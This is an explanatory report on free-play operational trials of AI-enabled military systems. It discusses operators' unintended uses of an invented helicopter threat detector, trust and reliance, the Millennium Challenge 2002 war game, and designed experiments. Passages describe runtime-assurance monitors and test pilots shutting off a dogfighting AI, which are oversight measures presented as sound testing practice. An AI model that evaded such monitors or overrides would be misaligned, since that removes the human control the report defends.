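# Free-Play Trials for Finding Unintended Uses of AI Systems and Measuring Operator Trust and Reliance

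## What a free-play trial is

A free-play trial is a test in which the people who will operate a system decide for themselves when, how and for what to use it, while testers watch and record what they do. The term comes from military exercises. In this report, the system is AI-enabled, meaning that it is equipment or software that does part of its work with an AI model. An operator is a person who uses the system to do a job, rather than an engineer who designed it or a tester who evaluates it. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) recommended such trials in guidance of April 2024 because operators who are free to choose may invent uses that the designers didn't plan, and because their choices are evidence of how far they trust the system and rely on it.

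### Operational testing

Free play is one way of doing operational testing, the second of two phases in US defence testing. In the first phase, developmental testing, engineers check components and prototypes for things such as an engine's reliability or the range at which an aircraft's sensors detect a threat on a simple flight. In operational testing, military operators attempt missions with a production-representative system, one that matches what the forces will receive, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. US law requires operational testing before a system goes into full-rate production or reaches military users.

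*Informing the Warfighter*, a CHANCE article on statistics in defence testing, uses a family car to explain the difference between developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests cover fuel economy, crash safety and whether the radio connects. An operational test checks whether the family can get to the shops, to work and to the beach, and whether Dad can use the navigation system to find a new doctor. The article's military cases show why operational tests are needed. The Navy tested a helicopter-borne laser for finding sea mines in clear water off Florida, where it performed acceptably. In murky water like that of the Persian Gulf, its performance fell much further than the Navy had predicted, so the tactics guides were wrong. An aircraft radio link worked well between two aircraft but often failed among four, the usual number on a mission.

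Much testing of AI happens even earlier, when a developer runs the model on examples with known answers and counts how many it gets right. The score describes the model's performance on those examples. The test involves no operator, mission or deadline, and crews can still misread or switch off the display of a model with an excellent score. The testing frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced in May 2024 reflect this distinction, with separate frameworks for models, for how people and equipment work together, for fitting a system's parts together, and for operational testing. That December, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set out procedures specifically for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

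The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on such tests in 2021. Its report, *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), sets out three questions: whether the tool is useful, whether it is usable, and whether operators use it appropriately or instead neglect what it offers or rely on it in ways they should not. Testers can partly answer the first two by inspecting the tool and interviewing its users, but to answer the third they have to watch what operators do.

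### The helicopter's threat detector

The CDAO's April 2024 guidance illustrates the difficulty with the example of a helicopter detector that warns the crew of threats. Its designers tuned it to be cautious, so it raises many false alarms. Crews who do not know this notice that the detector points at dangerous things on the ground and start using it to find targets.

For its intended purpose the cautious setting is sensible. A missed missile launcher can cost the aircraft and everyone aboard, while a false alarm costs an unnecessary turn. Some invented figures show what happens when the purpose changes. Suppose a helicopter passes 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real threats, and suppose the detector flags 99% of the threats and 10% of the harmless objects. On average it will raise about 10 true alarms (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and 99 false ones (0.10 × 990). The chance that any one alarm marks a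 real threat is then

9.9 / (9.9 + 99) ≈ 0.09.

Turning away at every alarm protects a crew very well, but a crew that fires each time hits something harmless ten times out of eleven.

In a test of the intended use, testers fly crews past mock launchers, count the threats that the detector misses, time the crews' evasive turns, and check that false alarms do not stop anyone from flying the aircraft. The detector rightly passes. More flights, worse weather and rougher terrain would not change that verdict, because the crew would still treat every alarm as a warning, as the test plan tells them to. The testers might record the false-alarm rate accurately and find it acceptable, as it is for a warning device. The danger appears only when a crew with a different job uses the detector because it is at hand and seems to help.

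### Unintended use, trust and reliance

An unintended use, which some writers call "off-label use" after the medical phrase, is any use that the designers did not provide for. The term does not imply blame. Crews might find a harmless use, such as sounding the detector's alarm before take-off to check that their headsets work. They might also find a helpful one, such as picking landing sites where the detector stays silent, provided the ground is within its range. The detector's low threshold makes it a poor target finder but a good guide to where threats are absent. With the figures above, it stays silent on about 891 objects, of which only 0.1 on average is a threat, so silence is wrong about once in nine thousand cases.

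A crew that uses the alarms to find targets without knowing that most are false is making an error. It would be deliberate misuse if the crew knew this and cited an alarm as grounds for firing at something it already wanted to hit. The two could look identical on a cockpit recording, so testers also have to find out what the crew believed. Better training or a clearer display would address the error, while misuse would require supervision and discipline. Because crews have good reason to behave when testers are aboard, a free-play trial will probably catch honest mistakes more readily than abuse.

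Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of people, machines and setting, rather than from any one of them alone. In the helicopter case, the threshold is reasonable, the crews are competent and the mission is ordinary, but the combination causes trouble. Emergent behaviour overlaps with unintended use but can occur without it. When the radio link failed among four aircraft, the failure was emergent even though the operators were using the link exactly as its designers intended.

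Trust, in this literature, is a person's belief that they can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is using the system or acting on its output under the same uncertainty. A person can easily have one without the other. A pilot may distrust a detector but still follow it because nothing better is available, or trust it but ignore it because there is no time to look. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

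Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. The helicopter crews' confidence in an alarm is justified when they are deciding whether to turn away but badly misplaced when they are deciding whether to shoot. A questionnaire that asked them how much they trusted the detector would miss this difference. Defence officials now want testers to examine calibrated trust and emergent behaviour before the operational phase as well. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, lists both among the areas where early testing will be critical to avoiding costly rework.

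### How much freedom

In a scripted test, testers decide in advance on the tasks, the conditions and how the system will be used. The helicopter can again illustrate the steps between a scripted test and complete freedom.

| Kind of test | What testers fix | What operators decide | A possible instruction to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | Task, conditions and use of the system | Almost nothing | Fly this route and turn away whenever the detector sounds |
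| Fixed task, free method | The task | How to do it, and whether to use the detector | Cross this valley and avoid the missile launchers |
| Fixed mission, free task | The goal | Which tasks to take on, and with what equipment | Stop the enemy column before it reaches the bridge |
| Fully open use | Safety limits and the length of the trial | Everything else | Carry on with your normal duties for a month |

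The target-finding error cannot occur in the scripted test. It is unlikely when the task is to cross the valley, because the crew has no reason to look for targets. It becomes likely once the crew has to find a column of vehicles, so in this case a fixed mission with free tasks would be enough. Fully open use could lead crews to invent uses unrelated to any mission the testers thought of, but the testers have to wait for this to happen. Each crew will also have met different events, so it is hard to tell whether one crew relied on the detector more than another or just had more opportunities to do so.

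The second ambiguity in "free" is whether it describes the test conditions or how the crew uses the equipment. CHANCE defines free play as avoiding control over test conditions, and lists it among older methods that produced realistic tests but lacked the scientific process needed to describe performance across a wide range of conditions. That criticism concerns leaving weather, terrain and the enemy to chance. Testers could fix the terrain and the opposing force and still let the crew use the detector as it liked, or they could leave the weather to chance while dictating every use of the equipment. The criticism applies most strongly to trials that control neither the conditions nor the use.

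### Free play in war games and exercises

In military exercises, the freedom has usually belonged to commanders, especially the opposing side's commander. The Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941 are an early American example. General Lesley McNair wanted to expose weaknesses in the army's training. He told his deputy Mark Clark to "keep the directive as simple as possible", and Clark worked out the scenario with a filling-station road map, according to Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II*. The first exercise put 472,000 troops into the field, according to War on the Rocks (2021). The Red force had orders to invade Blue territory and destroy the enemy near Lake Charles, and the two sides manoeuvred over 3,400 square miles for five days. In the table's terms, this was a fixed mission with free tasks. The phrase "free play" is still used in training. *Free Play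 Training*, by the Marine captains Brusch and Hotvet (2012), ties the subject to the unscripted character of counterinsurgency.

Organisers sometimes reject the results of free play. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed the operation in a war game and lost several carriers. The umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend their superiors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002). The American fleet then sank the carriers in the actual battle.

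The Naval Institute told that story because of Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that had just ended. US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002, with more than 13,500 personnel and a mix of live and simulated forces. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess a concept of fast, coordinated warfare called "rapid decisive operations". The head of the command, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that "this is free play" and that the opposing commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, had the opportunity to win.

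Van Riper took him at his word. He knew that Blue, the American side, could intercept electronic communications, so he sent sensitive messages by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. He then struck first, firing missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft under radio silence. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack sank nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

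Van Riper described what followed in a secret report written days after the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backward from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare had judged the losses much heavier. When analysts then discovered that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer removed every hit by those missiles, which lowered the officer's total by one ship.

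The restrictions on Red had begun before the attack. Red could not start any significant offensive action between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because Blue's side lacked the staff to respond. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Control messages from that day had Red's air defences switch on their radars to "absorb expected BLUE strikes". A week later the control group scripted the surrender of two of four islands by Red's troops, because Blue did not have enough force to take all four. Van Riper concluded that after 29 July Blue had not faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who could win.

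Van Riper had commanded the side whose options the organisers were cutting, and others judged the organisers less harshly. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command itself, was subtitled "Setting the Mark". Micah Zenko, a writer on war games, pointed out to Jones that a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises that could not sensibly go ahead without the fleet. That is a fair reason for refloating the ships, but it does not make what came afterwards a test. In October 2002 the U.S. Naval Institute still treated whether the organisers had scripted the outcome as an open question, but the control group's own messages, which Van Riper reproduces, leave little doubt that the group scripted a good deal of it.

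Millennium Challenge did not test an AI-enabled system, and it restricted an enemy commander's freedom, so the parallel with operators and their equipment is loose. But testers with a schedule to keep and expensive ranges to fill are under the same pressure as its organisers, which gives them a motive to steer operators back to the intended use as soon as they stray from it. Van Riper's report also suggests a partial remedy. It lists each restriction and grades how much most of them damage the assessment, from minimal to very significant. A similar log would let readers separate what happened under free play from what happened after somebody intervened.

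### Two purposes and three rivals

The CDAO's two purposes for free-play trials have different requirements. To discover unintended uses, testers want variety and time, and even one crew using the system in an unexpected way counts as a result. To measure reliance, they need many occasions when an operator could choose whether to use the system. They also need to know whether the system was right each time, because the usual formulas count how often people follow correct and incorrect output. A trial can therefore reveal the target-finding crews without giving a dependable estimate of how common they are.

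Free-play trials compete with three other approaches for money and range time. The first is designed experiments, in which testers vary the conditions by a statistical plan so they can separate the effect of each one. The second is to look for likely misuses before ordinary operators use the system, either by having analysts work them out on paper or by having specialists try to provoke them. The third is field monitoring, in which the system is released and testers record how people use it and how well it performs.

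## The case for letting operators use the system freely

Operators often use equipment in ways its designers never had in mind, and some of those uses are improvements. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to destroy stationary targets such as buildings, but aircrews who later needed to hit moving vehicles worked out how to do it with the same bomb. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) cites the GBU-12 as a reason to expect that forces will adapt autonomous systems too. The department thinks testers will probably have to prove that these adaptations work, because no operator will be at the controls all the time.

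If operators are going to find new uses for a system anyway, it is better for them to do so first on a test range, with dummy weapons and the recorders running. The department estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy action and friendly units that an autonomous system could meet may easily run to billions or trillions, too many for planners to list in advance or for any trial to cover. In free play, operators at least spend the hours on situations that their own jobs lead them into, which planners would otherwise have to guess.

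### Freedom, time and monitoring

The CDAO's April 2024 guidance lists three conditions for discovering unintended uses: operators are free to use the system in new ways, they have enough time to invent those uses, and testers monitor the system outside its standard operating conditions.

Freedom matters because operators tend to find new uses for a system when their usual tools can't do the job. A helicopter crew that can't find vehicles with its usual sensors may try the threat detector, but not if it has to follow a script for responding to alarms.

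Operators also need to be free not to use the system. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that advises the Pentagon, describes the standard practice as requiring test crews, openly or by implication, to use the system under test. Testers then can't see whether the crews would have chosen it. Porter and colleagues report that units leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment that their official procedures tell them to use. They offer this as an answer to people who say soldiers' trust is irrelevant because soldiers have to use what they are issued. Their evidence is what people told them in confidence, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But a scripted trial would hide every one of them, because the equipment works when the crew is ordered to turn it on.

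Trials need time because new operators are busy learning the official procedure. Only later do they learn the system's quirks, compare notes with other crews and find out which steps they can skip. Complacency also develops slowly, because people are bad at watching for rare events and gradually stop paying attention when they supervise a dependable machine. Porter and colleagues think that a short test with new operators is unlikely to reveal this, and they recommend a long "burn-in" period in which a unit uses the system before formal testing starts. If a trial is too short, testers see only beginners following the manual and may conclude that experienced operators will follow it too. The right length depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many crews take part.

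Testers need to monitor the system outside standard conditions because of the way many AI models fail. An aircraft's limits lie at well-understood edges, such as a maximum altitude, but with many machine-learning models a small change in the input can change the output sharply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the limits of acceptable performance may appear intermittently across the whole range of conditions. Operators who invent a use take the system into conditions where nobody has measured its performance. For example, a crew hunting vehicles might fly along roads and over farms, though the designers measured the detector's false alarms over empty hillsides. If the recorders run only on planned flights over the instrumented part of the range, testers may miss the new use, or see it without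 learning that the detector performs worse in those conditions.

### Testing people and machines together

Porter and colleagues also argue that tests should cover how systems affect one another. Forces usually test each system by itself and separately train people to make the systems work together. This has been good enough because people act as a "lubricant". When two pieces of equipment fit together badly, their operators notice and adjust. As machines take over more of the work, that adjustment disappears. Suppose an aircraft jamming the enemy's radio also drowns out a scout drone's navigation signals. The drone wanders off its route, and an artillery battery that depends on its reports fires late. A test of the aircraft with the drone would show the wandering but not the late fire, and a test of the drone with the battery would show neither. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers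 to bring together all the systems that would interact on a mission, and the people who would work with them.

They do not think software can replace human operators. In 2020 they wrote that a validated simulation of human decisions would mean somebody had already solved AI. Progress since then has weakened that argument, but an AI agent that flies the mission well is still a poor substitute for a crew that is tired, half-trained or bored. Testers would need records of real crews before they could trust a simulated one.

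Porter and colleagues do not count every surprise as emergent behaviour. They exclude, for example, a self-driving car that takes a short cut through a cornfield because it can't tell good driving surfaces from bad ones. Its designers failed to consider fields, and better planning would have put one in the test. Planners are much less likely to foresee an effect that depends on several people and machines reacting to one another. The helicopter crews' target-finding falls between these cases, because an analyst could have worked out the false alarms on paper, but only after thinking of that use.

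Their practical proposal is a regular joint exercise in which testers plan no test points in advance and let the systems interact freely. The exercise would mainly check whether simulations had predicted what the systems did, so it is not quite the trial that the CDAO has in mind. They come closer to that trial when they discuss trust, where they say that testers may have to make using the system optional and recommend a mix of structured tests and freer, observational ones.

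Porter and colleagues admit that the exercise has a serious weakness. So many things vary at once that testers can rarely tell why a system behaved as it did, and they have to find the cause afterwards in more controlled tests. The paper also advises against hunting for pleasant surprises, because it considers them rare and the search a poor use of test resources. It is referring to surprises in machine behaviour, such as the teamwork that OpenAI Five, a group of game-playing AI agents, learned without explicit training. Operators who are looking for a way to do their jobs may well find useful surprises more often, as the GBU-12 crews did. Still, the chance of catching a dangerous new use is a better reason to pay for a trial than the chance of finding a brilliant one.

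### A trial of the helicopter detector

A free-play trial of the threat detector might begin with choosing crews. In its advice on assessing training, the CDAO asks for representative operators and warns against using engineers, contractors and "golden" (hand-picked) crews. The warning applies at least as strongly to the search for unintended uses, because an engineer who knows why the detector is so cautious will not mistake an alarm for a target, and a star crew may find the column without help. Testers should take ordinary crews from ordinary squadrons of more than one kind, since attack and transport crews will want different things from the detector.

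The crews then take the same course that the forces intend to give everyone. If the designers add a briefing on the detector's false alarms that the service course leaves out, crews in the trial will stop using the detector to find targets, but crews in service will still do so. After the course, the crews fly with the detector for some weeks of burn-in, with the recorders on to capture uses that appear early.

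In the trial, testers give the crews a mission, such as stopping a column before it reaches a bridge, and don't mention the detector. They put tractors, fuel lorries and wrecked vehicles on the range along with the column and some mock missile launchers. The mock launchers can be a problem because, as Porter and colleagues point out, a human pilot can easily pretend that a friendly fighter is an enemy one, but a neural network usually can't. If the detector doesn't flag a plywood launcher, testers may not know whether it malfunctioned or correctly recognised a fake. They can build launchers that look real to the sensor, or ask for software that lets them relabel an object after the sensor has identified it.

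The logs have to show what the system did, under what conditions, and what the crew did next. People can't write all this down in flight, so Porter and colleagues want systems to record data about themselves and send it to the analysts automatically. For the detector, useful entries include every alarm, what set it off, the helicopter's course, where the crew pointed its weapons, and every time somebody turned the detector off. A crew that turns away after an alarm is using the detector as intended, but one that repeatedly swings its weapons towards the source is probably using it to find targets.

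Observers listen for the crew's reasons, which the log doesn't record. They can learn more about a crew's beliefs from a remark such as "it's got something by the barn" than from the switch positions. In the debrief, testers should ask the crew what it thought each alarm meant before showing a replay that shows what each object really was, because people who have seen the answer find it hard to remember what they believed without it. Testers should also ask what other crews have been doing, because a new way of using the system can spread through a squadron in an evening, and an observer aboard one helicopter will see only part of it.

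### Sorting and following up what crews invent

Testers, designers and commanders must then decide how to handle each new use. They can adopt it as an official procedure, train crews to do it properly, restrict it, or redesign the system. Their choice should depend on how much the use helps, how much harm it does when it goes wrong, and whether a crew can notice the problem in time. The table applies these criteria to four invented findings.

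| What crews did | Decision | What testers check next |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded the alarm before take-off to check their headsets | Adopt, and add it to the checklist | Whether crews become slower to react to real alarms |
| Chose landing sites where the detector was silent | Train crews to know when silence is good evidence | How often silence is wrong near enemy positions |
| Aimed at whatever set off the detector | Restrict at once, and consider a redesign | How many harmless vehicles crews attack with the detector on and with it off |
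| Switched the detector off over towns | Redesign to reduce false alarms there | Whether crews then leave it on |

Even a use that looks safe needs a follow-up test. With the figures used earlier, 10 of every 1,000 objects were threats and the detector's silence was wrong about once in nine thousand cases. Suppose that crews start choosing landing sites near the front line, where 500 of every 1,000 objects are threats. The detector still misses 1% of threats, which makes 5, and it stays silent on 90% of the harmless objects, which makes 450. The chance that silence is wrong is now

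5 / (5 + 450) ≈ 0.011,

or about once in 91 cases. The detector itself is no worse, but the crews are relying on it in a more dangerous place, and a helicopter on the ground can't turn away. Training would have to cover that difference.

The same arithmetic shows why target-finding might call for a redesign. Suppose engineers raise the threshold until the detector flags 80% of threats and only 0.5% of harmless objects. Over quiet country it would give 8 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so roughly 62% of its alarms would be real, compared with 9% before. The detector would be far more useful for directing a crew's attention, but still too unreliable to justify firing. It would also miss 2 launchers in every 10, which no crew would accept from a warning device. Engineers would therefore have to add a separate search mode, with a display that nobody could confuse with the warning.

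To check the danger, testers could send fresh crews after the same column, randomly assigning some to have the detector on and others to have it off, so that differences in skill or terrain are not mistaken for an effect of the detector. If crews attack no more tractors with the detector than without it, the finding was a false lead. If they attack more, commanders have evidence for the restriction. After a redesign, the crews should get more free play, because a search mode will give them new ideas.

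### Keeping a trial safe

Testers can reduce the risk of letting people improvise with an armed machine by limiting the consequences of their choices. A crew that fires a simulated missile at a tractor has made a real mistake, but nobody is hurt. Safety limits such as minimum altitudes and exclusion zones still let the crew make most decisions.

Systems that act on their own need more protection. Porter and colleagues describe Testing Autonomy in a Complex Environment, software that the US Air Force was developing. When a drone breaks a set limit, for example by leaving its permitted area, this safety software takes control from the software under test. The Department of Defense describes a similar arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a capable but unreliable model to a simpler and more dependable one. Before the trial, testers must also establish that the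 monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works, that the simpler model can do the job, and that the combination doesn't create new problems.

Testers should also look for hazards in the trial plan itself. The Department of Defense reports that experts examined the plans for flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which traces how each command could lead to an accident if it is given, omitted, or badly timed. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For instance, it was sometimes unclear how a person and the software were supposed to hand over control. A free-play trial has looser procedures than an ordinary flight test, so it probably needs such an analysis more.

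Safety limits also suppress some of what testers want to see. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed an AI program for dogfighting that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. It then put the program in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot aboard ready to turn it off and take over. The program no longer performed as it had in the simulator. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the test pilots to shut the program off.

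The pilots may have been right each time, but afterwards nobody could know what the program would have done next. In the helicopter trial, testers could agree in advance on the grounds for stepping in, log every intervention as Van Riper did at Millennium Challenge, and finish the interrupted flights in a simulator. They would then know where the gaps in their evidence are, even though they couldn't fill them all.

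Some capabilities are too dangerous even for a supervised trial. For these, Porter and colleagues suggest copying the way hospitals train young doctors. The forces first release the system for its least risky task, while it records what it would have done with its riskier functions. An autonomous aircraft might fly reconnaissance and record each target it would have jammed. Evaluators then use the record to decide whether to let it jam under supervision. This tests the system's decisions in real conditions, but it reveals little about what new uses operators would invent, because they can't experiment with the locked functions.

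### What a trial costs

A free-play trial takes up crews, aircraft and range time, and it may find nothing. Porter and colleagues agree that a full joint exercise for every ordinary system would be prohibitively expensive. They propose sharing the cost through one regular exercise that would serve many systems, including those already in service, and train troops at the same time. If systems record their own data, testers can also learn from exercises that other people have paid for.

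CNAS (2025) argues more generally for spending money on tests early. Design changes cost more the later they come, so catching a problem before the system reaches its users can save money. Adding a search mode to the helicopter detector, for example, is much cheaper before the factory has built several hundred units. The argument is weaker for free play, because crews can't improvise with a system until it works, and by then much of the design is settled.

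Short sessions with prototypes are a partial answer. The CDAO wants testers to put AI systems in front of operational users "early and often", and the crews could begin in a simulator with a rough version of the display. They would not invent every use that they would in the field, but they might well notice that the detector points at vehicles. Whether a longer trial is worth its cost depends on how many of its discoveries testers would have made anyway with cheaper methods.

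### What official documents require

Programmes are not required to follow the CDAO's April 2024 guidance. In February 2025 the Department of Defense repeated the recommendation in its guidebook for developmental testers, in a table credited to the CDAO. The table contains recommendations that planners provide resources for "free-play testing where emergence can arise from all agents" and follow up any emergent behaviour, along with a note that no off-the-shelf measure of emergence exists.

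The table lists free play only under emergence. Its separate entry on trust and reliance calls for measuring trust across operational conditions and comparing it with the system's performance, but does not mention free play. A planner using only the table might schedule free play to look for surprises and still measure reliance in a scripted test, where crews cannot choose whether to use the system.

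The guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025. The Department of Defense states that it is not a directive, and leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, which would exclude the helicopter detector. For the problem of operators and commanders changing a system's mission, it lists six methods:

- assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for its purpose
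- tests that mix live and simulated forces
- adversarial testing
- testing after the forces have accepted the system
- instruments that record the software's decisions
- runtime assurance

Free play is not on the list, although testers could build it into several of these methods.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing, took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds the department's components. As issued, it requires test organisations to "document unexpected outcomes that occur in the operational environment" and each programme's test team to document unexpected or emergent behaviour. Evaluators must also consider how often a system performed unintended tasks and whether users could recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

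The body of the manual does not mention free play. Testers must record the surprises they meet, but they don't have to give operators the freedom or time to produce any. A test organisation could apparently comply with a tight script and a short list of surprises. One requirement even leans towards scripts, since test plans must address surroundings that could push a system beyond its expected limits by "identifying and prioritizing test cases". The manual also defines emergent behaviour as arising among components within a complex AI system, while Porter and colleagues include people in their definition. Under the manual's definition, a crew's use of a warning device for hunting would count at most as an unexpected outcome rather than emergent behaviour.

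The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers attached. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but the department promised an update once test procedures for them matured. The February guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Yet free play probably has the most to offer with generative AI. A threat detector has one intended use, and a crew would find it hard to think of another, but an officer may ask a chatbot to summarise a report, draft an order and suggest a target in a single afternoon, and no designer can list all such requests in advance.

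## The case for testing under controlled conditions

A free-play trial may reveal that helicopter crews use a threat detector to find targets, but commanders may still not know how well the detector works at night or in rain. Crews fly where their missions require, so all the difficult flights may happen to fall on clear days. Defence statisticians therefore want testers to choose the conditions and vary several of them together in a designed experiment. CHANCE criticises free play for these reasons, and also criticises tests that stage one specialised combat scenario, repeat the single condition named in a requirement, or change one condition at a time.

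### From the 1998 report to the 2010 guidance

The argument goes back at least to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). A panel of the council, which advises the US government on science, had examined plans for testing several weapons, including the Longbow Apache attack helicopter. It found some good statistical techniques but no methodical approach to planning. Testers usually compared the requirements with averages and percentages calculated across all conditions, which hid the effects of individual conditions. The panel recommended that the test agencies make greater use of modern experimental design where appropriate.

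The National Research Council panel described operational tests as "in part, unscripted activities" and wanted testers to record the influential conditions they couldn't control. It warned that estimates would probably be substantially biased if analysts ignored those conditions.

The agencies took more than a decade to act. In May 2009 their commanders endorsed designed experiments in an agreement with the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational testing for the Pentagon. According to Warner's *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), they still disagreed about how to apply the method. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), the director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that he expected each plan to include a goal tied to the mission, numerical measures of success, a list of the factors that affect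 those measures, and a method for varying the factors. He also asked for calculations of how likely the test was to detect the differences that mattered.

### What an average can hide

A factor is a condition that may affect the result, such as time of day, and its levels are the values that testers try, such as day and night. CHANCE illustrates both with a test of a system that tracks a moving target. A trial succeeded if the system held the track for the required time. The test had three factors with two levels each: time of day (day or night), target size (small or large), and target speed (slow or fast). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

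*Taking the Next Step*, a fuller account by Lillard and Freeman of the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that the test took 168 trials. Lillard and Freeman used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success depends on several factors together, and found that the system performed extremely badly against large, fast targets at night. An analyst who averaged the results for each level separately might have missed this and concluded that the system held its track more than 75% of the time in every case.

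Some invented figures show how every average can look good while one combination fails. Suppose the system holds 95% of tracks in seven of the eight combinations but only 25% against large, fast targets at night, and testers run each combination equally often. The average for night is then

(3 × 0.95 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.775.

The averages for large targets and for fast targets are also 0.775, and the overall average is about 0.86. These averages do not show that the system loses three out of four large, fast targets at night.

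The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In the real test, the effect of darkness depended on the size of the target, and speed made the problem worse. Testers who change one condition at a time can easily miss an interaction. With the invented figures, they might start with small, slow targets by day, then test small, slow targets at night, large, slow targets by day, and small, fast targets by day. They would see 95% every time because they never tested large, fast targets at night.

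The example is better evidence against averaging than against free play, since both analyses used the same 168 trials. If a free-play trial logged the time of day and each target's size and speed, analysts could fit the same regression. But crews might hardly ever pursue a large, fast target at night. A plan that divided the 168 trials evenly among the combinations of conditions would put 21 in that one, whereas a free-play trial of the same size might have two or none.

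### How many runs are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. The National Research Council explains the calculation behind the Longbow Apache test, which compared the new helicopter with the older Apache. Testers wanted a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 60%, and accepted a 10% risk of declaring an improvement when there was none. The number of chances to fire that each type of helicopter needed was

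n = 2 × [(1.28 + 1.28) / d]², where d = 2 arcsin √0.6 − 2 arcsin √0.5 ≈ 0.201.

The two values of 1.28 come from the normal curve, one for each 10% risk of error. The quantity d is the difference between the hit rates, measured on a scale that keeps their random variation roughly constant. The formula gives about 325 for each type. Detecting a rise to 80% would take only 32, while detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,310.

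Such calculations help testers resist budget cuts that would make a test useless. CHANCE describes how the Navy considered halving the number of live shots in the test of a long-range anti-ship missile. The test team showed that the smaller test would leave out important ranges and angles of attack, and would have too little power to show whether the Navy's simulation matched the real missile. The Navy needed the simulation to cover situations it could not afford to test.

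A test with enough statistical power to answer one question may have too little to answer another. In *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), a DOT&E memo to the Navy's test agency, Gilmore complained that nearly every test plan relied on comparing one overall average with one requirement. If a system always fails in one environment and always works in another, an average success rate of 50% describes neither. He wanted tests to include enough runs to detect differences between conditions.

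Few programmes can do hundreds of runs in every condition, so statisticians use results from one condition to learn about others. The National Research Council gives a fictitious example of eight missile shots, one at each of four distances with and without an obscurant such as smoke. If the obscurant adds the same amount to the miss distance at every range, all eight shots help to measure its effect. The variance of the estimated miss distance for each combination, a measure of uncertainty, then falls by 37.5%. If the miss distance also grows linearly with range, the variance falls by between 52.5% and 72.5%.

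These savings depend on the assumptions, the first of which is that smoke and distance do not interact. If analysts had assumed that darkness affected large and small targets equally, they would have obscured the failure that the regression found. A small designed experiment can therefore miss an interaction too, but its planners at least have to state which interactions they are ignoring.

### When crews choose the conditions

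Free play also makes it harder for testers to tell whether the AI helps, because crews decide when to use it and their reasons may affect the result. In the invented example below, crews can switch an AI aid on or off, and most use it by day.

| Time | Successful runs with the AI | Successful runs without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Night | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
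| Total | 49 of 60 (82%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

In the totals, the success rate is 32 percentage points higher with the AI, but the AI makes no difference within the day runs or within the night runs. The runs with the AI succeeded more often because most of them took place in daylight, when the task was easier. Statisticians call this confounding, because the use of the AI and the time of day vary together and the totals don't separate their effects.

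Here the analysts can correct the mistake by giving day and night equal weight. The success rate is then (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65 both with the AI and without it. But to do this they need a record of the time of day, and runs with and without the AI at both times. If every crew had used the AI by day and none by night, no calculation could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the time of day.

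Testers have confounded factors even in tests they controlled. In tests of a guided rocket called the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, they fired every low-altitude shot at short range and every high-altitude shot at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but DOT&E could not tell whether altitude or range was the main cause. A designed experiment prevents confounding only if its designers vary the factors separately.

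The 2013 memo also explains why a good log is not always enough. Testers planned to vary whether threats came at an assault ship from one direction or several, but they would only record the exact angle of each threat, not choose it. The ship's guns were not symmetrical, so the angle could matter, and the trial might never include the worst one. The testers were steering the targets by remote control, so they could easily have chosen the angles.

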